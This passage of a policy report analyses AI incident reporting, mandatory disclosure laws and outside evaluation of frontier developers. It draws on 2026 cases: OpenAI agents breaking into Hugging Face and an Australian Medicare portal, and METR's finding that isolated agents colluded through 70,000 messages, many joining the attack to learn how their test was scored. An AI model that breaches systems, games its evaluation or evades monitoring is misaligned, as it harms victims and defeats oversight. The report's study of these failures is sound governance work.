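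We know little about how members use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It says these exchanges helped members improve their systems and helped the forum write guidance on cyber and biological risks. But it does not say how many warnings members sent or identify any incident. In 2025, Felstead found "very few public details" about the mechanism, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* also found its use unclear.

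The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies have used the forum to share information about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. An unnamed person told the newspaper that American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley developers billions of dollars in profit a year.

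This shows that close competitors can share information when they want to. But the companies were reporting what others had done to them, and each had its own revenue to protect. A developer has much less reason to report that its own agent broke into somebody's computers. The agreement's wording could cover such an incident, since the break-in may reveal a vulnerability or a capability for autonomous action, but the forum's published examples are mostly about people attacking or misusing models.

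The agreement also does not provide for notifying an organisation harmed by a model, unless that organisation is a member. Another voluntary scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would try to do this. An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed it on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the draft would have members report incidents and near misses in confidence, promptly notify affected organisations and analyse failures together without assigning blame. Krell expects the near-miss reports to be the most valuable, because the news never covers an agent that tests a boundary and fails.

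### What the law requires

Several governments have made some incident reports compulsory. The table summarises the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply with it, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
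|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California |
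| Deadline | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
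| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests, with anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Broadly follows California's approach |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

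The deadlines differ less in practice than they appear to, because each is counted from when the developer learns of the incident or decides that one has occurred. A company that takes two months to notice a failure can therefore still report it on time.

The reporting triggers also exclude many failures that other developers could learn from, though this keeps the number of reports manageable. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels are better for near misses and minor incidents. It also warns that companies will share less if voluntary sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members have an interest in narrow reporting duties, but the concern is reasonable.

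The forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause. The EU's code partly avoids this problem by asking for a short first report, regular updates and a final report once the developer has resolved the incident. Early notice can matter a lot. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between discovering a software vulnerability and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, even New York's 72-hour deadline would often be too late for a warning about an exploitable flaw.

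### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible, judging by the dates in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
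| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 30 July | After a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations, in incidents going back to April |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, alongside outside reports from METR and Redwood Research |
| 9 September | Reuters reports that Anthropic has disclosed a fourth incident |

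OpenAI discovered its role seven days after the attack ended. By then it would have gained little by staying silent, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have traced it. That makes OpenAI's candour less impressive. Still, OpenAI and the outside investigators published much more than was needed to identify the culprit.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that companies will sometimes volunteer bad news. However, its competitor was already getting most of the criticism, which may have made the news less damaging to release. At least one of Anthropic's incidents had gone unreported for about three months.

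Anyone could read these public disclosures, including developers outside the Frontier Model Forum. We do not know whether members also used the forum's confidential channel, so we cannot tell whether the agreement made the warning faster or more detailed.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian government had no such early warning. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medical services gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the agent accessed public and non-public files linked to an older data portal, and the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories.

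| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| August | OpenAI discovers the incident |
| Early September | Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles meets OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| 10 September | OpenAI informs the Australian government |
| Late September | The incident becomes public, and the government orders a rapid review |
| 12 October | A parliamentary committee sends the prime minister early advice on AI |
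| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations and announces plans for a regulator |

UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays a Guardian report, says OpenAI informed the government in mid-September rather than on the 10th. Head Topics says the notice went to a low-level public email inbox, which might explain the difference if officials did not read it immediately. It also says Marles met Altman about a week before the government received formal notice.

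The direct harm seems to have been small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said there was no sign that the agent had obtained personal data. OpenAI said its own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*.

OpenAI took between one and three months to discover the incident, depending on the exact dates in June and August, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A reporting deadline would have affected only the second delay. OpenAI would have missed California's 15-day deadline if it learned of the incident before 26 August, and New York's 72-hour deadline whichever day in August it learned.

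But neither state's law would have applied, probably, because nobody died or was injured and the incident was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. Reports under both laws also go to a state office, which has no general duty to pass them on to a foreign victim.

A voluntary arrangement is weakest when only the developer knows that something has gone wrong, which partly explains the difference between the two cases. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and disclosed it within days, whereas the Australian authorities had to rely on OpenAI to tell them.

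The delay does not prove opportunism, however. OpenAI had not yet discovered the incident in June or July, so it could not have withheld information about it then. It may have spent some of August and September establishing what the agent had done. It sent the notice to a public inbox, perhaps out of indifference or perhaps because nobody at OpenAI knew whom to contact. If the problem was mainly poor monitoring and the lack of a known contact, a shared protocol would have helped more than a fine.

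### Australia's planned regulator

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the rapid review with several other agencies, including Services Australia, which operates Medicare's systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One of the victims thus helped review the incident. The government published the 18 recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether Services Australia itself should have noticed the agent. Albanese suggested that the government withheld the findings for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

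The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The fourth is to explore legal protection for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The review also suggests a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting these recommendations created no new duty.

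The separate plan for a regulator, which ministers announced the same day, would go further by making rapid notification compulsory. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies would have to report "immediately" when their models go rogue. But Piper Alderman notes that the government has not yet defined a notifiable incident or said how quickly companies must report one. Okaz reports that the government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

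OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, according to Okaz. They acknowledged that such reporting was still voluntary. Their support is consistent with the theory of underprovision, because a company that has to admit its failures is at less of a disadvantage if its rivals must do the same. They also gave up little by supporting a law that already looked likely.

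### Did the late disclosure cause the change?

There is a case that the Medicare incident influenced Australia's decision to plan an AI regulator. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws rather than the mandatory guardrails for AI it had considered earlier. Less than a year later, and about seven weeks after the incident became public, the government was planning a regulator. Ministers called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and the recommendation that reports be "time-bound" directly addresses the delay.

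Lake's rule can explain why a minor breach would have this effect. In the earlier worked example, the voluntary arrangement was worth 65 when the damage from opportunism was 100 and its probability was 30%. If a late disclosure convinces a government that the probability is 50%, the value falls to 45, even though the damage has not changed. That is less than the 60 for a self-regulatory body and equal to the 45 for an authority. Australian ministers may have been alarmed by how long they had gone without knowing about the breach.

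On the other hand, the European Union, California and New York had all adopted reporting duties before the agent gained access to the portal, so governments can decide to require reporting without a late disclosure to prompt them. According to Piper Alderman, each of the six duties in Australia's plan also reflects a recommendation in the parliamentary committee's letter. Several of these duties, such as publishing safety frameworks and allowing independent evaluation, have little to do with disclosure, so a late email is not a reason to impose them.

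It is also hard to separate the effects of the delay from those of the breach. If OpenAI had reported the incident in June, Australians would still have learned that a foreign company's agent had entered a government system and that, as Head Topics reports, it had apparently broken no current law. The breaches at Hugging Face and elsewhere had already made such incidents a political issue.

The late disclosure therefore probably hastened a change that other incidents and foreign laws had made more likely, and made notification a more prominent part of it. We could be more confident if the government published the full review or its earlier plans for the AI standards. Evidence that ministers still opposed a regulator in August would strengthen the case that the Medicare incident was a cause, but would not show whether the breach or the delay mattered more.

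### Would compulsory reporting make developers look less hard?

A company can report only the failures it knows about. If every failure it finds leads to a report, an investigation and perhaps a prosecution, it may search less thoroughly. A reporting law could then make the official record look better while making companies less safe.

Suppose it costs a developer $1 million to search its records for incidents, and there is a 50% chance that it will find one. Finding it early saves the developer $4 million. Without a duty to report, the search is worth $1 million on average (0.5 × 4 − 1), so the developer will search. If the law requires the developer to report what it finds, and each report costs it $3 million, the search is worth −$0.5 million on average (0.5 × (4 − 3) − 1), so the developer will not search and the government will get no report.

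Legal protection can solve the problem if it removes enough of the cost. If it reduces the cost of a report from $3 million to $1 million, the search is worth $0.5 million and the developer resumes it. But suppose only $1 million of the original cost comes from official penalties, and the rest from lawsuits and lost customers. Immunity from penalties then leaves a cost of $2 million, and the search is worth nothing. The developer may also need confidentiality.

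American aviation's reporting system offers confidentiality and limited immunity to individual pilots, who often know about their mistakes without having to search for them. An AI developer has to pay people to look through its agents' activity, so protection has to encourage it to search for incidents as well as report them honestly.

Australia's parliamentary committee recommended expanding "limited use" protections. According to Piper Alderman, these restrict when authorities can take enforcement action against a company using information it voluntarily disclosed. They do not protect the conduct itself, so an agency that discovered the same facts independently could presumably still act on them. Also, once the law requires companies to report an incident, a protection limited to voluntary disclosures might cover only the near misses and minor failures that companies do not have to report.

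The government has agreed to explore such protections but did not mention them when it announced the regulator. Head Topics says companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. This would discourage late reporting but would not by itself encourage companies to look for incidents.

The government can also penalize developers for negligence if they don't look for incidents. Suppose the developer in the example does not search, and there is a 50% chance that an outsider will discover any incident that has occurred. Since the chance of an incident is also 50%, the developer would pay a quarter of the penalty on average. A penalty above $2 million would make searching the better choice, even if each report still cost $3 million.

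Australia's proposed duties to maintain security controls and manage serious risks could support a penalty of this kind. The "failure to prevent" offence could too, since a company that searched its records thoroughly could more easily show that it had taken reasonable steps. But unless the protections also covered this offence, it might discourage companies from reporting serious failures, because a report could give prosecutors their first evidence.

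There is little direct evidence on which effect would be stronger in AI. Anthropic searched its records and disclosed its incidents, although nobody appears to have required it to search. So companies sometimes look without a legal duty, but they might not keep looking if each discovery could lead to a prosecution. In the Medicare case, Australia had no reporting law, and OpenAI still did not find the incident quickly. California's yearly summaries may eventually help, but a fall in reports could mean either that models had become safer or that companies had stopped looking. To tell which, the state would need to compare the reports with incidents that victims or outside investigators discovered independently.

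The regulator must also be able to use the reports it receives. According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could test models and investigate serious incidents. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that a duty to report does not create the ability to respond. A single, well-staffed contact point for developers would at least prevent another notice from arriving in a public inbox.

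Protection in one country may not be enough for developers that operate in many. An Australian promise to limit how a report is used would not necessarily stop an American plaintiff or a European regulator from using it. Developers may therefore ask for limits on what governments can pass to each other, including through channels such as the one for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Stricter limits would make reporting safer for developers, but other countries would learn less from the reports.

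## Third-party oversight: invited evaluators, accords and required audits

Outside the European Union, a developer can usually decide whether anyone examines it. It also tends to choose the examiner and set the limits of the examination, and it often pays for it. A company may therefore pass because it is careful or because it picked an examiner who would not look hard, and outsiders may be unable to tell which.

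Publishing more does not solve this problem. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Miles Brundage, Askell's co-author on the 2019 paper on cooperation, spent seven years at OpenAI and later founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports his view that companies are working out the norms by themselves and that nobody forces them to use outside experts.

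### Access, independence, publication and power

An examiner needs access to the evidence, which may mean the model, the company's records or its staff. It needs enough independence to report bad news without losing its income, and the right to publish its findings, or at least tell a regulator, without the company's permission. Somebody also needs the power to act on those findings. An arrangement can be strong on one of these requirements and provide almost none of the others.

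Suppose Norland, the invented developer, has a serious flaw in the system that monitors its models. An evaluator that can read Norland's records has an 80% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 40% for one that can only test the finished model. An evaluator that finds the flaw has a 90% chance of reporting it plainly if its income is safe and it is free to speak, but only a 50% chance if Norland could drop the evaluator or edit its report. Once the flaw is reported, Norland has a 50% chance of fixing it by choice, and a 90% chance if a regulator can order it to.

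With the weaker option at every stage, the chance that the flaw is found, reported and fixed is 10% (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). Full access alone raises this to 20%, and the stronger option at every stage raises it to 65%. Better access therefore helps, but the flaw will probably go unfixed if the evaluator is reluctant to report it and nobody is required to act on the report.

Access to records is becoming more important because tests of finished models are becoming harder to interpret. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that when a model recognises a test, evaluators struggle to work out how it would behave in ordinary use.

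An honest evaluator can still have a financial reason to soften its findings. Suppose Norland pays an evaluator $2 million a year and plans to keep it for four more years. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of ending the contract, its expected cost to the evaluator is $4 million. A soft report might cost the evaluator $20 million in lost business if someone exposed it. If the chance of exposure is below 20%, the soft report has the lower expected cost.

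There is good experimental evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been choosing and paying their own auditors. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the central fund alone may not explain the improvement. Repeating an AI evaluator's work would also be harder than remeasuring the smoke from a chimney.

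### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The most revealing outside examination of a frontier developer so far took place at the developer's invitation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

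METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that they did so mainly to understand how their test would be scored. Nobody could have learned this by testing OpenAI's publicly released models, because the evidence was in OpenAI's own logs.

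METR is also more independent of developers than a commercial auditor would be. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. Most of its funding comes from other donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses a large amount of free access to companies' models. A developer therefore cannot cut METR's funding, but it could make METR's work more expensive by ending free access, or impossible by denying access entirely.

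Some critics doubt METR's independence for a different reason. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a partisan site, argues that the outside evaluators belong to the same AI safety movement as Anthropic's founders. METR's funding rules do not address this objection. But shared worries about catastrophe could make an evaluator either lenient with a company it admires or more severe than any commercial auditor. The best evidence would be whether METR publishes equally damaging findings about every company that lets it in.

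Some evaluators accept developers' money. Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI pays outside testers in cash or subsidised computing power, and that payment does not depend on the result. OpenAI also reviews their drafts to remove confidential or dangerous details. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside assessments help keep the company from simply confirming its own conclusions and help it decide whether to release a model. Reviewing drafts is reasonable when a report might help an attacker, but the company alone decides whether a detail is confidential or only embarrassing, unless the contract lets the tester appeal.

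In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had no legal right to OpenAI's records and could not order OpenAI to change anything. METR also became involved after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, when OpenAI had a strong reason to show that it was being open. We know much less about incidents that no victim noticed and no developer invited anyone to investigate.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

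On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a more permanent arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, under which each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also expand outside evaluators' access.

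Third-party evaluators who are already inside a company can notice that a team has skipped a test, or that a risky experiment is about to start, without waiting for an incident or an invitation. A company's promise to slow down is also much easier to believe if outsiders can see whether the company is keeping it.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Those supervisors work for an agency that can punish the bank, whereas METR's staff would work inside Anthropic with the company's permission, which it could withdraw.

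"Employee-like" is also an ambiguous standard. Most employees cannot read all of their company's internal documents, and nearly all have agreed to keep its secrets. An evaluator with the same access and confidentiality obligations as an engineer would learn a lot but could tell the public very little.

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says they have given less access than originally promised. He thinks this is because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and inconvenient. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

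In Lake's terms, each side risks opportunism by the other. The company might hide its failures from the evaluator, and the evaluator might leak the company's methods. Restrictions that guard against leaks also make it easier for the company to hide failures.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

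OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* relays a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went beyond this but did not publish the details.

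The researchers believe these reasons were a pretext. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he thinks the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. The researchers' letter says that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

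We cannot tell from these statements whether the dismissals were fair. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and it may have good legal reasons not to publish its evidence. But an employer that wanted to punish critics would probably give the same explanation. The two sides' accounts of the contact with outsiders are consistent, but they disagree over whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals.

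The dispute matters for oversight whichever account is right. Logs are rarely clear on their own, so an investigator needs employees who are willing to say which ones to read and what the company did about them. If employees cannot tell which conversations might get them fired, the careful ones will say less. Wang warned that anyone at OpenAI who worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

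The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. According to KJZZ, OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

OpenAI held the residual rights of control in this case. It decided what its employees could tell METR in situations that the rules did not clearly cover, and it judged afterwards whether they had said too much. A written agreement could have given some of those rights to others, for example by letting employees answer any question from an accredited evaluator, binding the evaluator to secrecy, and sending complaints about leaks to an arbitrator.

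### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that others at the meeting did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos.

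The accord describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and the possibility that a model will break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
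- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord's layers of oversight resemble those used by banks and public companies, and they have advantages. An executive in charge of a launch can easily ignore a safety team that reports only to them. Independent directors are less involved in the launch, although they still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders.

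According to National Law Review, the accord does not name auditors or specify their qualifications, their methods or what would make them independent. It does not require anyone to publish the results. It also has no deadlines, penalties or supervising agency. A company could hire an auditor next year, give it a narrow task, keep its report secret and still claim to have honored the accord.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an auditor might have helped to design the controls it is judging, or that customers might take a favourable report on a small part of a system as an endorsement of the whole. She recommends that auditors disclose their commercial relationships before they start and explain what they left out. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would gain from stricter standards that her competitors could not meet, though her examples do not depend on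 her motives.

The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. The Cato Institute, which generally prefers limited government, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

### When a public promise becomes enforceable

American consumer-protection law might give the accord some force that its text does not. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Broadly, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company said something likely to mislead reasonable customers about a matter that would affect their choices.

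A company's voluntary promises can become enforceable, as Facebook's privacy promises did. In 2011, the FTC accused the company of deceiving its users about who could see their information. Facebook settled, and the resulting order required independent assessments of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The order also carried penalties for violations, which the original promises had not. In 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating the order, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

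The same case also gives reason to be cautious about auditors. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which Facebook hired to carry out the assessments, judged its privacy controls effective in a report covering early 2015 to early 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that data on its users had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

Such a case would be harder to bring over the accord. A company can nearly always claim that its controls are "robust", and one that openly abandons a promise may not have deceived anyone. The FTC would have a much stronger case if a developer advertised a model as independently audited when the auditor had hardly examined it. More precise promises would therefore be easier to enforce, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

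An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so it cannot have begun as an attempt to enforce an accord the companies signed in late September. We know of no charges or findings so far. The inquiry shows that the agency is interested in the industry, but not that it will treat a safety pledge as an enforceable promise.

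### State laws on audits and auditors

By August 2026, three states had passed laws requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). A law can require a framework without requiring developers to let anyone check it. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will influence AI governance well beyond the state.

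Illinois legislators sought to require outside audits through SB 315. California's SB 813, as it stood in the spring of 2025, would instead have let developers choose whether to have their AI models certified by private bodies approved by the state's attorney general. Developers that obtained certification would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

That reward could persuade developers to accept audits voluntarily, but it would also make a lenient certifier very valuable to them. A developer that expected certification to save it $50 million in lawsuits would gladly pay a few million dollars more for a certifier that asked fewer questions. The attorney general would need to watch the certifiers closely, and injured people would bear some of the cost of any mistake.

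Under its 2025 text, California's AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law requires. The agency would also take reports of misconduct. Enrolment would let the public see who the auditors are, but it would not show that they are competent or stop a company from choosing the most lenient one.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has gone further than these bills in some respects and been more cautious in others. In autumn 2026 it shared with members of Congress a draft federal bill based on a framework it had published in June. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce.

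Outside evaluators would register with the department and regularly review each developer. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would be legally required to report it to the department within 72 hours. This would differ significantly from the voluntary arrangements, because evaluators would have to report the risk even if their client objected. Baker Botts does not mention any rule about who would pay the evaluators. If each developer paid its own, evaluators might still hesitate to call a risk imminent.

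The bill would let the federal government stop a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the thresholds in California's definition of a catastrophic risk (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model.

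Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents developers have disclosed came near these thresholds. Suppose an evaluator discovered that Norland had skipped half of its safety tests and hidden this from its board. Norland might have broken the law, but the government could halt its model only by also showing that a catastrophe was likely soon. That would be much harder to show without the skipped tests, which would have produced the evidence.

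A judge does offer a company protection against a government that wants to punish it for political reasons. OpenAI has proposed giving the government even less power. Its June 2026 blueprint would require evaluation by the federal testing centre, then called CAISI, but would not let the centre block a release, according to Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology.

### Amodei's November proposal

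On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay that would give the government much more power than Anthropic's draft bill. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists its five principles, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains them in more detail:

- Developers would assess the risks before they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before its release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
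- Government agencies, or private testers that the government licensed, would test and audit the models. The authorities could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer would admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
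- The authorities could block a model whose capabilities had passed a set level without matching safeguards.

The fifth principle most affects who can stop a model. The draft bill would require the government to show that a catastrophe was near, while the November proposal would require it to show only that a model had reached a certain level and that its developer's safeguards had not reached that level. In the Norland example, the missing tests alone could be enough to stop the model.

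The powers over internal use would depend on the embedded evaluators. A regulator can see when a company releases a model, but without someone inside the company, it may not know that engineers have started using a new model to design its successor.

The waiting period is meant to keep people involved in that process. In full recursive self-improvement, AI systems would design and train their successors without human involvement, and each generation might arrive before anyone understood the last. If a developer produced a new generation every six months and stopped work on the next one during the wait, a delay of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to eight or nine months and slow progress by a quarter to a third. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

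Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait, which would slow the same developer by only about 7%. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve the model's behaviour.

| | White House Accord | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the examiner | The developer | The Department of Commerce registers evaluators | The government tests models itself or licenses others to do so |
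| Who pays the examiner | Left open, so probably the developer | No rule in Baker Botts' summary | Not settled in the outline |
| What must be reported | Findings, to a committee of the board | Major incidents, and listed imminent risks within 72 hours | Risk assessments and serious incidents |
| Who can stop a model | The developer | A federal judge, at the department's request | A government agency, after a set procedure |
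| Effect on state laws | None | Overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

The last row shows a tension in Anthropic's position. Baker Botts says the draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A few weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to exceed it in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or he may count these subjects among the exceptions. Amodei also opposes giving companies legal protection merely for complying with safety rules, the incentive offered in the early version of SB 813.

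Thezvi supports most of the proposal but worries about enforcement. He suspects that a reluctant company could write whatever risk report a law specified without changing its behaviour. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a framework to comply with California's law that is separate from the policy it uses for its own decisions.

Others object to the power the proposal would create. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The proposal does call for a defined procedure, but an agency that could stop a company's internal research would need further safeguards, such as published reasons and a quick appeal. It would also need far more money and staff than the federal testing centre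 has now.

Some critics think the proposal is much too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

### Why some developers ask to be bound

Companies seldom ask for governments to have the power to shut down their products. Amodei's reason for asking, according to Infocom, is that the public is endangered if even one company retreats from its voluntary commitments. By this reasoning, a careful developer wants rules because they would also bind its less careful rivals.

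Anthropic's delay shows how a developer can lose ground by being careful alone. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. If a law delayed every developer by six weeks, Anthropic's lead would stay the same. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic could have avoided losing ground by lobbying for the rules and doing nothing else until they passed, so the delay is some evidence that it is sincere.

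However, outsiders cannot check how much of the delay was a sacrifice. One critic quoted by Hot Air suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. An embedded evaluator who had seen the original schedule could settle the question, if Anthropic allowed them to answer it.

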